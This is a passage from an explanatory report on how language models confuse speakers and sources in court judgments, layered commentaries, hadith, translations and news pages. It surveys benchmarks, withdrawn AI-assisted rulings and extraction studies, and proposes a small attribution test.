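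The researchers then trained several classifiers based on RobBERT, a small Dutch language model. These are the best F1 scores that any of them achieved for each label, in per cent:

| Label | Irrelevant sentences removed | All sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 93 | 87 |
| Reasoning | 81 | 68 |
| Facts | 73 | 61 |
| Submissions | 63 | 59 |

Even with the irrelevant sentences removed, the classifier that scored best on submissions missed 38% of them, and 37% of the sentences it labeled as submissions were something else. Sheth and colleagues conclude that tasks that depend on finding the parties' claims still need human review.

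One example shows why submissions are so hard to classify. In a dispute over a loan, the court's assessment states that a forced sale of the borrower's home would be an abuse of the power to enforce the debt, without "she argues" or "according to". In the next sentence, the court says that it rules as follows, so a reader can infer that the previous sentence gave the borrower's position. But the classifiers judged each sentence without its neighbours. They could use the section heading, but that helped only slightly, since here the borrower's claim appears under the heading for the court's own assessment.

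So part of the low score comes from a restriction that an assistant reading the whole judgment would not have. According to Sheth and colleagues, models with more context consistently did better in *LegalSeg* (2025), a study of more than 7,000 Indian judgments. The LegalSeg labels are also more useful for identifying speakers, because they separate the petitioner's arguments from the respondent's. The Dutch label combines both sides' arguments, so a perfect score on it would not show that a model could identify which party had made a claim.

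Sheth and colleagues also prompted three general language models, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, to do the task. All did worse than the trained classifiers, even with examples in the prompt. This shows that the task is not trivial for small models, but not how well the largest current ones would do.

In *Making Judicial Reasoning Visible*, Chih (2025) trained a language model on Taiwanese criminal judgments to recognise legal interpretation, assessment of the evidence and application of the law to the facts. The model was about 70% accurate. All three categories are the court's own reasoning, so the task did not test whether the model could tell the judge's statements from anyone else's.

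### Lower courts and outvoted judges

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean benchmark in which models assess candidate summaries of cases, has a clear example of a model losing track of which court held what. In one case, the Supreme Court of Korea held that a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked the capacity to make it. It rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. The model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court had upheld that reasoning. This is the same mistake as in *Chizmar*, except that the model failed to detect it in a summary instead of writing it.

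Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted a summary of the same case that stated the outcome correctly but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court. Such a summary contains no misattribution, but a reader would not learn that the courts had disagreed or why the Supreme Court thought the lower court was wrong.

The evidence on dissents is even more limited. *Vichara* and *LegalSeg* have no label for them, so a program could label every sentence correctly under those schemes and still confuse the majority with the minority. The Dutch judgments contain no dissents, because Dutch courts do not publish them.

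Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) provide a small amount of evidence from Canada in *CanLegalRAGBench*. They wrote 532 realistic legal questions with the help of a language model, and had law students and a paralegal answer them from court decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open-weight models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, then answered the same questions. Another model split their answers into claims and checked whether the retrieved passages supported each one.

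As with Westlaw, finding the right case solved only part of the problem. When the models worked from their own search results, 23% to 29% of their claims lacked support. When the researchers gave them passages only from the right decisions, 20% to 25% still did.

An unsupported claim may be a sensible conclusion that no single passage states rather than an error, so Zhao and colleagues examined two samples of 25 unsupported claims. They judged 58% of one sample and 40% of the other to be hallucinations, including rulings credited to the wrong document. Allowing for this, they estimate that between 8% and 29% of all claims were hallucinations.

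They called one type of error "hierarchical flattening", which includes mistaking a minority opinion for the majority's. It made up 11.54% of the labels for 25 sampled claims, probably three out of 26. Those three may not all have involved a dissent. The confusion occurs, but the sample is far too small to show how common it is.

### Two rulings withdrawn in July 2025

Judges' staff have also put AI errors into court documents. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes, and both later explained in letters that staff had used AI tools. Most of the mistakes seem to have been inventions rather than confusion about who said what in a source.

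On 30 June, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company. On 22 July, the company's lawyers wrote to him about errors in his opinion. According to an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), the opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases, in which courts had granted motions to dismiss, not denied them. It also credited numerous quotations to decisions that did not contain them.

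The opinion also attributed quotations to the defendants that were not in the sources it cited. In a letter asking Neals for an explanation, Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, identified two such quotations (Grassley, 2025). In the first, a defendant named Todisco had supposedly stated in public that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". In the second, the company had supposedly claimed to have all the controls it needed for approval.

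Those two quotations may have been the most serious errors. Shareholders in such a case must identify the company statements that misled them, and at this stage the court generally assumes that the facts they allege are true. When the court quotes the company, it should therefore be reporting what the shareholders' complaint says the company said. But the company's lawyers pointed out that the shareholders had never alleged these statements. The opinion therefore contained evidence against the defendants that neither side had put forward.

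The errors briefly reached another case. Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* reported that shareholders suing a different company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited the CorMedix opinion to support their own claim. They stopped relying on it after the defence objected. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July and issued a new one in August, again refusing to dismiss the CorMedix case.

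In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, breaking the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. Drafts normally go through several reviews, including a citation check, but the office published this early draft by mistake before any of them.

In the second ruling, on 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes the law as banning diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. In a separate letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) wrote that the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the law, made factual statements that the record did not support, and cited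 declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) by four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity to draft the order from public documents in the case file. As in New Jersey, the office published an early draft that had skipped the usual review. Wingate had first called the mistakes "clerical". In his letter, he said he had meant that nobody had confirmed certain information, not that the legal reasoning was wrong.

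The reported errors can be sorted by what seems to have gone wrong:

| Ruling | Error | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| Neals | Statements by the defendants that the cited sources do not contain | Invented quotation |
| Neals | Quotations credited to decisions that do not contain them | Invented quotation, or real words from the wrong container |
| Neals | Granted motions reported as denied | Real case, reversed outcome |
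| Wingate | Declarations by four people who are not in the case | Invented speaker, or a speaker from another case |
| Wingate | Misquoted state law | Altered quotation |

None of these cases clearly shows real words credited to the wrong speaker, as in *Bragg*. The closest are the quotations credited to the wrong decisions. Some of the quotations might exist elsewhere, though Today's General Counsel reports that at least one, attributed to *Dang v. Amarin*, does not exist. It is also unclear from Neals's letter whether the intern gave ChatGPT any documents. If not, its mistakes are not evidence of how well it reads a source. Wingate's clerk did use Perplexity on an actual case file, so the extra people in that order are a more worrying sign that a model can fail to stick to its source.

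Researchers are starting to separate such errors more carefully. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI agents, has one label for inventing a source, such as Article 1300 of a civil code with 1,260 articles, and another for misdescribing a real source. Its other labels for errors about legal authority cover confusing the rank of two sources and citing the wrong paragraph. Crediting a defendant's words to a court would have to count as misdescribing a real source, a label that also covers many errors unrelated to speakers.

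People also make these mistakes in documents with no disclosed AI use. A footnote in Grassley's letter to Neals mistakenly lists Wingate as the judge in the CorMedix case. Grassley also wrote that the replacement opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one, but Neals's reply quotes a footnote from the replacement opinion that does mention it.

Neals put his ban on generative AI in writing and strengthened the review of drafts. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff to print and attach every cited case. The printed cases should expose invented quotations from other decisions. They would not have exposed the four missing witnesses, because finding that error requires comparing the draft with the case file. They would expose a *Bragg* error only if the second clerk read the passage closely enough to see that Linden was the one making the announcement.

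That kind of reading takes time. In the Canadian study, experts needed more than an hour per question on average just to judge whether the retrieved documents were relevant. Courts also lack good figures on the problem, so it is hard to know how much checking they need. The administrative office told Grassley, in a letter quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, that it knew of incidents involving AI and court filings only anecdotally and did not track them nationally.

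## Annotated classics, anthologies and translations

An annotated classic can have even more layers than a court opinion, because later commentators explain both the text and earlier commentators. In a 2026 study of a Chinese classic, software grouped notes from five editions with a score of 97.7%. But it received the notes already separated from the main text, and the score does not measure whether it could tell commentators apart. No published test seems to measure whether models credit a translator's wording, or an editor's introduction, to the original author.

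### Five editions of one classic

Since the Han dynasty, Chinese commentators have placed their notes inside the main text, in smaller characters and double columns. Readers who wanted several commentators' views needed several editions, so scholars began to compile the notes into single books called collected commentaries. *From Inline Notes to Collected Commentaries* (Liang, Su and Huang, 2026) tried to automate this work for the *Classic of Mountains*, an ancient account of mountains, rivers and strange creatures.

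They used five editions, which differ in how they mark the commentator's own words:

| Commentator | Date | What the notes contain | Cue for the new comment | Notes | New comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Pu | 321 or later | Guo's notes | None needed | 974 | 974 |
| Wu Renchen | 1667 | Guo's notes, then Wu's | "Renchen comments" | 1,374 | 962 |
| Wang Fu | Before 1759 | Guo's and Wang's, merged | None that separates the two | 843 | 1,064 |
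| Bi Yuan | 1781 | Guo's notes, then Bi's | "Yuan comments" | 1,517 | 970 |
| Hao Yixing | 1804 | Guo's notes, then Hao's | "Yixing comments" | 1,686 | 1,493 |

Guo's notes are the oldest surviving ones on the work, and all four later commentators drew on them. In three of the later editions, a formula such as "Yixing comments" marks where the later commentator's words begin, but readers have to know that the words before it are Guo's. Many notes contain no new comment. Judging by the counts in the table, at least 547 of the 1,517 notes in Bi's edition are entirely Guo's, so a model that credited every note to Bi would be wrong about more than a third of them.

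Wang's edition is harder because he worked Guo's notes into his own. He also put his notes at the ends of sentences instead of directly after the words they concern, so one of his notes often combines material from several of Guo's.

### The note about the water-horse

One passage describes the *shuima*, or water-horse, which looks like a horse but has patterned forelegs and an ox's tail. Guo's note comes right after the forelegs and the tail. Here is how the passage continues in Hao's edition:

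| Content | Speaker | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| *Bi* means the forelegs. | Guo | A word in the main text |
| A horse with a black back and patterned forelegs is called *lou*. | The *Rites of Zhou*, quoted by Guo | The patterned forelegs |
| Creatures of the same kind as the water-horse came out of a lake in Dunhuang under Emperor Wu. | Guo | The water-horse |
| "Yixing comments": according to Zheng, *lou* should be a different character, for the smell of a mole cricket. | Zheng, quoted by Hao | A word in Guo's note |

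Guo's note is placed as if it were about legs and tails, but its last part is about the whole animal. Hao's comment is even further from the main text, because it explains the word *lou*, which the main text does not contain. The word comes from the *Rites of Zhou*, and its attribution chain in this edition is ⟨Hao, Guo, *Rites of Zhou*⟩. If someone moved Hao's comment into a new book without Guo's note, it would explain a word the reader had never seen.

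Wang's note on the water-horse also includes the story of the lake, but does not mention Guo. The word "comment" follows, and then Wang's own argument that the river in this passage is probably the Black River. The word marks where his argument starts, but doesn't show that the story before it came from someone else.

### Two prompts and a grouping step

Liang and colleagues processed each paragraph of each edition as follows:

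1. They separated the main text from the notes and gave every note an identifier.
2. A first prompt asked a language model which words of the main text each note was attached to. Liang and colleagues call these words the anchor. The prompt also asked for the entry that the passage belongs to, usually a named thing such as the water-horse.
3. In the editions by Wu, Bi and Hao, the system split off Guo's notes from the later comments.
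4. A second prompt asked what each new comment actually explained, and whether it dealt with the wording of the text, the meaning of a word, or the identity of a thing. The model could divide a comment that did more than one of these.
5. SikuRoBERTa, an encoder trained on classical Chinese, turned the anchors and the notes into vectors, and an algorithm grouped similar ones across the five editions.

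For Guo's water-horse note, the first prompt should return the phrase about forelegs and tail. The second should then divide the note into a part that explains *bi* and a part that identifies the water-horse.

The grouping had two rounds. The first merged notes that shared nearly the same opening layer, which in most cases meant that they repeated the same note by Guo. The second merged notes with similar anchors. A group could normally hold only one note from each edition, which stopped a chain of loosely similar notes from running together. Wang's edition was exempt from this rule in the second round, presumably because the model had divided some of his notes. (This is also why the table lists more new comments than notes for him.)

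The 5,463 comments formed 2,440 groups. A scholar can now read several commentators' notes on the forelegs in date order. Guo's note appears once, at the top, with Hao's remark about *lou* below it.

### What the 97.7% measures

Liang and colleagues scored the system by checking its output by hand for one section of the book, about 18% of the data. They chose DeepSeek-Chat as the language model after comparing it with Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini.

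| Step | What counts as right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | Finding the anchor and the entry | 82.7% accuracy |
| Second prompt | Finding what the comment explains and what kind of comment it is | 85.3% accuracy |
| Both prompts | Weighted average of the two | 84.0% accuracy |
| Grouping | Putting the right notes together | 97.7% F1 |

The 97.7% is an average of three F1 scores that researchers use for grouping tasks. Of the pairs of notes that the system grouped, 99.3% belonged together, and it found 95.3% of all the pairs that belonged together.

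This was probably the easiest step. The five editions have almost the same main text, and Wu, Bi and Hao reprint Guo's notes, so the algorithm was often matching near-copies. It also grouped notes by anchor, not by what they explain. A system could put Guo's water-horse note in the right group but treat the whole note as a comment on legs. The 85.3% is more relevant to that mistake, though it covers the kind of comment as well as its target. All the scores may be slightly high, because the reviewers corrected the system's answers instead of writing their own, which makes borderline answers easier to accept.

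None of the scores measures whether the system identified the speaker correctly. This hardly matters in Wu's, Bi's and Hao's editions, where a simple search for the formula would find most of the boundaries. In Wang's edition the system does not try to identify speakers, because Liang and colleagues treat everything in his notes as his own contribution. The collected commentary therefore lists the story of the lake under both Wang's name and Guo's. Anyone counting opinions in that group would find two commentators vouching for the story, though one may have copied it from the other.

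Liang and colleagues don't report accuracy by edition either, only counts of notes. The errors suggest that Wang's edition was the hardest. They attribute most grouping errors to his notes and to variant characters in the main text, and most errors in the prompting steps to wrong anchors and badly divided comments. It is unclear whether Wang's notes caused errors because he merged two speakers or because he moved the notes to the ends of sentences.

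A fairer test of reading would have a model label every phrase as the classic's, Guo's or the later commentator's, using either the printed page or plain text without the difference in character size. Wang's edition would be the most useful here, because Guo's own edition gives many of the answers.

### Commentators on Nachmanides

Jewish commentaries on the Torah raise a similar problem. The Spanish rabbi Nachmanides, who died in 1270, included unexplained hints of mystical teachings in his commentary, and later writers explained them in commentaries on his. Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Reception*, used language models to compare 38 of his comments with 347 responses in 20 later texts.

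The models turned each passage into a network of concepts, joined by relations such as "symbolizes" or "commentedOn", and linked each element to the words that supported it. On 12 held-out passages, F1 ranged from 74% for GPT-4o to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen 3.5, the model that processed the whole collection, scored 88%.

But the scores came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two scholars of the tradition judged 147 relations and agreed only weakly on which were correct (kappa 0.18). On the 60 where they agreed, Gemini's agreement with them was close to chance (kappa 0.04). Miller and colleagues therefore use the scores only to compare systems. By the experts' judgment, 40% of the "commentedOn" relations were wrong, compared with 12% of the vague "associatedWith" ones. The models seldom invented a connection, and more often gave a real one a label that a scholar would dispute.

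As in the Chinese study, people did the first step. The researchers had already collected each response and matched it to the comment it answers, so no model had to separate Nachmanides from his commentators.

The texts contain good material for such a test. On the Tower of Babel, the commentary *Me'irat Einayim* repeats a numerological reading by Menahem Ashkenazi and then rejects it on the grounds that Nachmanides did not explain secrets that way. A model has to distinguish the commentator, Ashkenazi and Nachmanides, and Ashkenazi appears only so that the commentator can disagree with him, like Doyle in Harmon's opinion. Miller and colleagues' main comparison counts the concepts that two texts share. By that measure, a commentator who quotes a reading in order to reject it looks much like one who accepts it. They warn about this and went back to the texts before drawing conclusions.

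Conventional names can also cause errors. Miller and colleagues point out that "the Rav of blessed memory" refers to Nachmanides, not to Tif'eret, one of the ten divine powers in Kabbalah. Presumably one of their networks had linked the phrase to Tif'eret, which would turn a speaker's name into part of the doctrine.

### Hadith and its chains of transmission

Hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, are unusual in stating their own attribution chains. A hadith typically opens with its *isnad*, the list of people who passed the report on, followed by the *matn*, the report itself. Scholars traditionally judge the chain by its least reliable narrator and examine the content separately. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) explains these rules and proposes applying them to AI agents.

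The chain comes first and uses set phrases, so software can separate it from the report fairly well. *Rezwan* (Asgari-Bidhendi, Ghaseminia and colleagues, 2025) used language models to build a collection of 1.2 million narrations. Six experts rated a random sample of 1,213 and gave the separation of chain from report an average of 9.3 out of 10. They rated 67 narrations from an older, hand-compiled collection at 9.63.

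These are ratings, not percentages of correct answers. Asgari-Bidhendi and colleagues also excluded from the averages the 5.85% of sampled narrations with error rates above 60% in translation, vowel marks or fidelity to the source. More seriously, 15.25% of the sample was not hadith. If some of that text was a compiler's remark or a jurist's opinion, the collection presents one person's words as a report about the Prophet or an imam. The published results do not break down the 15.25%.

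Separating a hadith's chain of narrators from its report is only the first step. In *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models*, a critical review of the field, Haque and Islam (2026) call this the most mature task and consider it much harder to work out which person each name in the chain refers to. In one study, a system did well on artificial chains but worse on real ones. Even human annotators sometimes disagree about the boundary between chain and report in longer texts.

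Haque and Islam found few computational studies of hadith commentary. They call for models that distinguish the report, the commentator's paraphrase of it, the legal conclusion someone draws, and the limits a particular school of law puts on that conclusion. This is similar to distinguishing a party's argument from a court's holding. A model that missed these distinctions in a commentary could present a jurist's inference as the Prophet's command.

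Some tests leave out the *isnad*, the chain of narrators. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) removed it from each hadith before its 4,000 hadith questions were written, because the narrators' names could reveal which collection the hadith came from. This is sensible for testing what models know about the reports, but a high score doesn't show whether a model can follow a chain.

Other studies look at answers that models give to questions about Islam, where the likely mistakes include a wrong name and no name at all:

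- In an example from *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026), a model credited a prayer to the wrong prophet, Hūd. A second model, whose job was to detect such errors, accepted the answer.
- According to *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026), answers commonly used phrases such as "scholars have said" without naming a scholar, school or source. Outright invention was less of a problem than missing attribution.
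- *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) includes 15 questions that name a false author. One asks how al-Ḥillī organised the hadith in *Al-Kāfī*, a collection that al-Kulaynī compiled.

The last of these is one of the few tests that involve the compiler of a work. But the question contains no text from *Al-Kāfī*, so a model can correct the question only from memory.

### The Talmud, Greek scholia and Sanskrit commentary

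The Talmud would suit a test of nested sources very well, since its rabbis often pass on a teaching in the name of an earlier rabbi, but no such test seems to exist. The closest work, *Style Classification of Rabbinic Literature for Detection of Lost Midrash Tanhuma Material* (2022), describes a program that uses style to assign paragraphs of a medieval anthology, the *Yalkut Shimoni*, to the works they were taken from. The program doesn't identify which rabbi is speaking.

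*Automatic Detection of Complex Quotation Patterns in Aggadic Literature* (2025) provides expert labels for Bible quotations in rabbinic works, showing where each quotation starts and ends and which verse it comes from. When an author breaks a verse into several fragments, each fragment has its own label and is linked to the same verse. Labels like these could help test whether a model can separate scripture from a rabbi's explanation of it.

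Scholia, the notes that ancient and medieval scholars left on Greek texts, also seem to have no published model test. Existing projects mostly digitise and catalogue them. For example, *HERITRACE in action* (2025) describes a database of modern scholarship on Greek commentary that distinguishes several families of notes on Homer. These families would help someone design a test, because a model might fail to tell them apart.

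*A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthānatrayī with Śaṅkara's Bhāṣya* (Maharaj, 2026) presents a reading aid for a set of Sanskrit Hindu scriptures and the philosopher Śaṅkara's commentary on them. The source file stores the scriptures and commentary separately, so the software never has to tell them apart. Maharaj evaluates the grammatical analysis of words, which in the commentary gives every occurrence of a word form the same entry, regardless of context. However, Śaṅkara often quotes scripture without marking it, so a reader who searched only the commentary for his vocabulary would also find words from the scriptures.

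### Translators and editors

The closest evidence on translators and editors comes from programs that sort bibliography references into fields. A reference to a chapter in a translated anthology can name an author, a translator and an editor, and the program must distinguish their roles.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing* (Zhu, Colavizza and Romanello, 2026) tested this kind of sorting on papers and books in the humanities and social sciences. The models did much worse when references appeared in footnotes. Given whole German papers, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached an F1 of 74% when the references were in a list at the end and 55% when they were only in footnotes, though the footnote-only group had just 20 papers. The key fields in the scoring were title, authors and year, and Zhu and colleagues report no separate score for editors or translators.

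*RenoBench* (sarin, Alperin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,000 references, 30% of them to books, has the same gap. It reports results for surnames, given names, titles, sources, volumes, issues and years. If a model listed a translator as the author, neither set of published scores would reveal it. Even a perfect score would show only that a model handles the reference correctly, not that it distinguishes the translator from the author while reading the book.

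The translator may now be a model, which increasingly complicates the question. Asgari-Bidhendi and colleagues used a model to translate every narration into 12 languages, with an error rate of 4.8% in the sample. Miller and colleagues disclose that Claude drafted the English translations of the medieval commentators quoted in their paper, and that they then checked and corrected the drafts. Readers of the whole paper can find that out, but a model given only a retrieved passage probably could not.

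### A small test of translators and editors

A useful first test would not need much material. Imagine an anthology called *Letters from the Salt Coast*, with this entry by Ilse Brandt:

> *Brandt never forgave the harbourmaster. (Ed.)*
>
> I have no quarrel† with the harbourmaster. He did what the storm allowed.
>
> † *German "Streit", which can also mean a legal dispute. (Tr.)*

A model would receive the page and answer questions such as these:

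| Question | Right answer | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| What does Brandt write about her relations with the harbourmaster? | That she has no quarrel with him | Crediting the editor's introduction to Brandt |
| Who chose the word "quarrel"? | The translator | Crediting the translator's wording to Brandt |
| Who mentions a legal dispute? | The translator, in a note | Crediting the note to Brandt or the editor |
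| What was Brandt's first sentence in German? | The page gives only "Streit" | Inventing a quotation |

The model should also summarise Brandt's views in two sentences, from a prompt that doesn't hint that the speakers matter. This is closer to what people ask for, and it could expose mistakes that the direct questions would help the model avoid.

Thirty such pages would give 120 answers to the direct questions. The authors should be invented, so that no model could answer from memory. Half the introductions should agree with the letters and half should disagree, so that a model couldn't learn to expect a contradiction. Each page should also have a plain-text version without italics or paragraph breaks but with the "(Ed.)" and "(Tr.)" labels kept. Any drop in score on the plain-text version would show how much the model depends on layout.

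An answer would earn a point only if it got both the speaker and the claim right. The results should also list who was wrongly credited, because mistaking an editor for an author does different damage from the reverse. For the summaries, two people who had not seen the model's name would mark each claim as Brandt's, the editor's, the translator's or unsupported, and report how often they agreed.

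Two other people should answer all the questions first, so that the researchers can drop any that careful readers dispute. With 120 answers and a score near 90%, the margin of error would be at least five points either way, since questions about the same page are not independent. That margin is too wide to rank similar models, but narrow enough to distinguish a model that rarely confuses editors with authors from one that does so a quarter of the time.

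## Retrieved web pages and whose words they carry

A news page can carry the words of a publisher, a reporter, a news agency, the people they quote, an advertiser and readers who comment. AI search tools usually convert the page to plain text before a model reads it, which can remove the names and boundaries that distinguish these speakers. Researchers have measured how much of a page's text the conversion keeps and how much page structure helps models answer factual questions, but nobody seems to have measured how often losing that structure causes a model to attribute words to the wrong speaker.

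### The layers of a news page

Here is a short page from the website of an imaginary newspaper:

> *Northmoor Gazette*
>
> Old bridge shut for repairs
>
> *By Lena Fox, with Northern Press*
>
> The council closed the bridge on Monday after engineers found rust in two cables. The engineers wrote in their report:
>
> > The bridge can carry cars safely at low speed.
>
> The council rejected that advice.
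>
> *Post by Amir Shah:* My street now has 400 extra cars a day.
>
> *Advertisement:* Drive with confidence. Book a free brake check.
>
> *Comments*
>
> *tidewatcher:* Just hold your breath when you cross. Works every time.

Northern Press is a news agency that sells its reports to many papers. Shah posted on a social network, and the *Gazette* embedded his post in the article.

| Part of the page | Speaker | What identifies the speaker |
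|---|---|---|
| Headline | Usually the *Gazette*'s editors | The name at the top of the page |
| Article | Fox or Northern Press | The byline, which doesn't show who wrote which sentence |
| Indented sentence | The engineers | The indent and "their report states" |
| Embedded post | Shah | His name |
| Offer of a brake check | A garage | The label "Advertisement" |
| Last line | A reader | The username and the heading "Comments" |

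A crude conversion to plain text might produce this:

> Old bridge shut for repairs The council closed the bridge on Monday after engineers found rust in two cables. Their report states: The bridge can carry cars safely at low speed. The council rejected that advice. My street now has 400 extra cars a day. Drive with confidence. Book a free brake check. Just hold your breath when you cross. Works every time.

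The indent around the quotation is gone, as on the casebook page. The byline is gone too, so the text no longer shows that an agency supplied part of the story. Shah's complaint now seems to come from the reporter, and a stranger's joke reads like the *Gazette*'s advice to drivers.

Real conversions often keep more than this. *CITECHOICE* (2026) examined 1,750 page texts from Exa, a search service that supplies AI models. Nearly all had line breaks and 93% had headings, so a heading like "Comments" could survive. But Exa discards typography and visual layout, so an indent or a frame around a post would be lost unless something else in the text marked it. Embedded posts can also disappear completely. *PIXELRAG* points out that some content appears only when a browser displays the page, so software that reads only the HTML misses it.

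### What text extractors keep

The programs that do this conversion are called extractors. They try to keep a page's main content and throw away menus, advertisements and other clutter. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, tested 13 of them on a collection of 2,008 pages. These are F1 scores, in per cent, for the words that six of the extractors kept from 793 articles and 113 forum pages:

| Extractor | Articles | Forums |
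|---|---|---|
| rs-trafilatura | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| MinerU-HTML | 92.8 | 79.4 |
| Trafilatura | 92.4 | 57.5 |
| dom-smoothie | 90.3 | 52.0 |
| ReaderLM-v2 | 88.0 | 58.9 |
| Resiliparse | 87.1 | 75.8 |

(Foley developed rs-trafilatura and tuned it on these pages, but it also had the best overall score on 511 pages that Foley had held back.)

Forums are harder partly because some extractors delete anything the page's code labels as a comment. That is sensible on a news page, where it would remove tidewatcher's joke, but on a forum the comments are the main content. The grading instructions in *ReScraper* (2026) likewise count comments as main content only on discussion pages.

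An extractor that deletes less keeps more text that it should remove. Foley also checked for short phrases that a correct extraction should leave out, such as text from menus and advertisements. Resiliparse kept 23% of these phrases and Trafilatura kept 7%. An advertisement kept without its label adds another passage whose speaker isn't named.

An extractor could get a perfect score without keeping the speakers apart, because Foley's measure ignores word order. "Shah said Fox was wrong" and "Fox said Shah was wrong" count as the same text, and attaching every username on a forum page to the wrong post would not lower the score. The reference texts also have no formatting to mark block quotations, and they keep the author's name in a separate field from the main content.

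The choice of extractor also affects what models learn, since developers use the same programs to prepare training data. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three extractors on the same web pages and applied the same quality filters to the results. Of the pages that passed, 61% did so with only one extractor. Models trained partly on pages with tables correctly answered 11.9% of a set of questions about tables when Resiliparse had extracted the pages, 3.7% with Trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText, which usually deletes tables. Losing structure can therefore weaken how well a model understands structure, though Li and colleagues did not test whether this extends to quotations or bylines.

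### Whether page structure improves answers

The most detailed measurements come from *Tessera*, which traced the evidence for 5,883 questions from Wikipedia pages to the model that answered them. Extraction lost only 1% of the relevant paragraph fragments, but 16% of the relevant table cells and 40% of the picture captions. Of the surviving table cells, 31% ended up in a passage without the table's main column headings, so the model received a value but not what it measured.

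In one of these errors, the model was asked who produced the film *Willy Wonka and the Chocolate Factory* and named the director. The extractor had kept the label "Produced by" but dropped the two names beside it, and left the director's name in place.

The *Tessera* system uses the HTML of retrieved pages to cut them into small units, such as a paragraph or a table row, and adds the page title, section headings and column headings to each unit. It then replaces the last of three retrieved passages with the most relevant units, so the model reads no more text than before. On 7,851 questions, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.7%, and by about 6 points in two other retrieval systems. In a separate comparison, the small units alone added 1.8 points and units with their titles and headings added 4.6, so most of the benefit came from the titles and headings.

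Keeping the HTML itself has helped less. *HtmlRAG* compared cleaned HTML with plain text and found that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did 2 points (eight questions) better with HTML on one set of 400 questions and 1.75 points (seven questions) worse on another. *Tessera* found that the full HtmlRAG method did no better than ordinary passages, but it tested the method on ten long Wikipedia pages, and HtmlRAG was designed for a handful of search results.

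Screenshots keep a page's layout, but their advantage over text also looks smaller than it did at first. *PIXELRAG* had found that screenshots beat text on Wikipedia questions. *Tessera* reproduced a lead of 4 to 5 points, then gave both systems a second program to reorder the search results. The lead shrank to between −0.4 and 2.6 points, so most of it had come from how the systems ranked pages rather than from what was visible on them.

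Screenshots have a clearer advantage on the only news collection in these studies. *PIXELRAG* answered 70% of questions about news images correctly using screenshots and 59% using text. The model scored 64% with no retrieval. But the screenshot system also found the right article about twice as often as the text system, so its advantage may again come more from searching than from reading.

Agents can also use a page's structure to read less of it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes agents that look at a page's sections first and open only the ones they need. They were 0.7 to 3.1 points more accurate than the best agents that opened whole pages, and used 21% to 51% fewer tokens.

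All of these tests use factual questions, and most use Wikipedia, whose articles have no bylines or readers' comments. Labelling a passage "comment by tidewatcher" would probably help a model in the same way as labelling a table cell "strike rate", but nobody seems to have tested this.

### The Tow Center's test of AI search

Even when an AI search tool is given an article's exact words, it may not identify where they came from. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight of these tools in February 2025. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to every tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all.

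The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 worst, with 94%. The researchers had chosen excerpts whose original source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. DeepSeek credited 115 of 200 excerpts to the wrong source. ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and never declined to answer.

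Some tools cited republished copies of articles instead of the originals. The *Texas Tribune* had a partnership with Perplexity, yet Perplexity's paid version cited copies for three of the ten *Tribune* articles. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects pages for it, but ChatGPT cited a copy of a *USA Today* article on Yahoo News. CJR doesn't report how often this happened overall, so these cases show only that it occurs.

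The test measures whether a tool can find an article, but not whether it can identify who said what in it. The researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers had blocked some of the tools, but a tool that could not find an article could have reported that.

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on newer tools. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the most relevant later study, measured how often chatbots cited the BBC when answering news questions. Grok 4 did so in 28.5% of cases, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. Most of the chatbots reached their correct answers through secondary sources. The BBC blocks AI crawlers, and a company that respects the block will cite it less, so this doesn't necessarily mean the chatbots failed to recognise the original source.

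### Copies that look like separate sources

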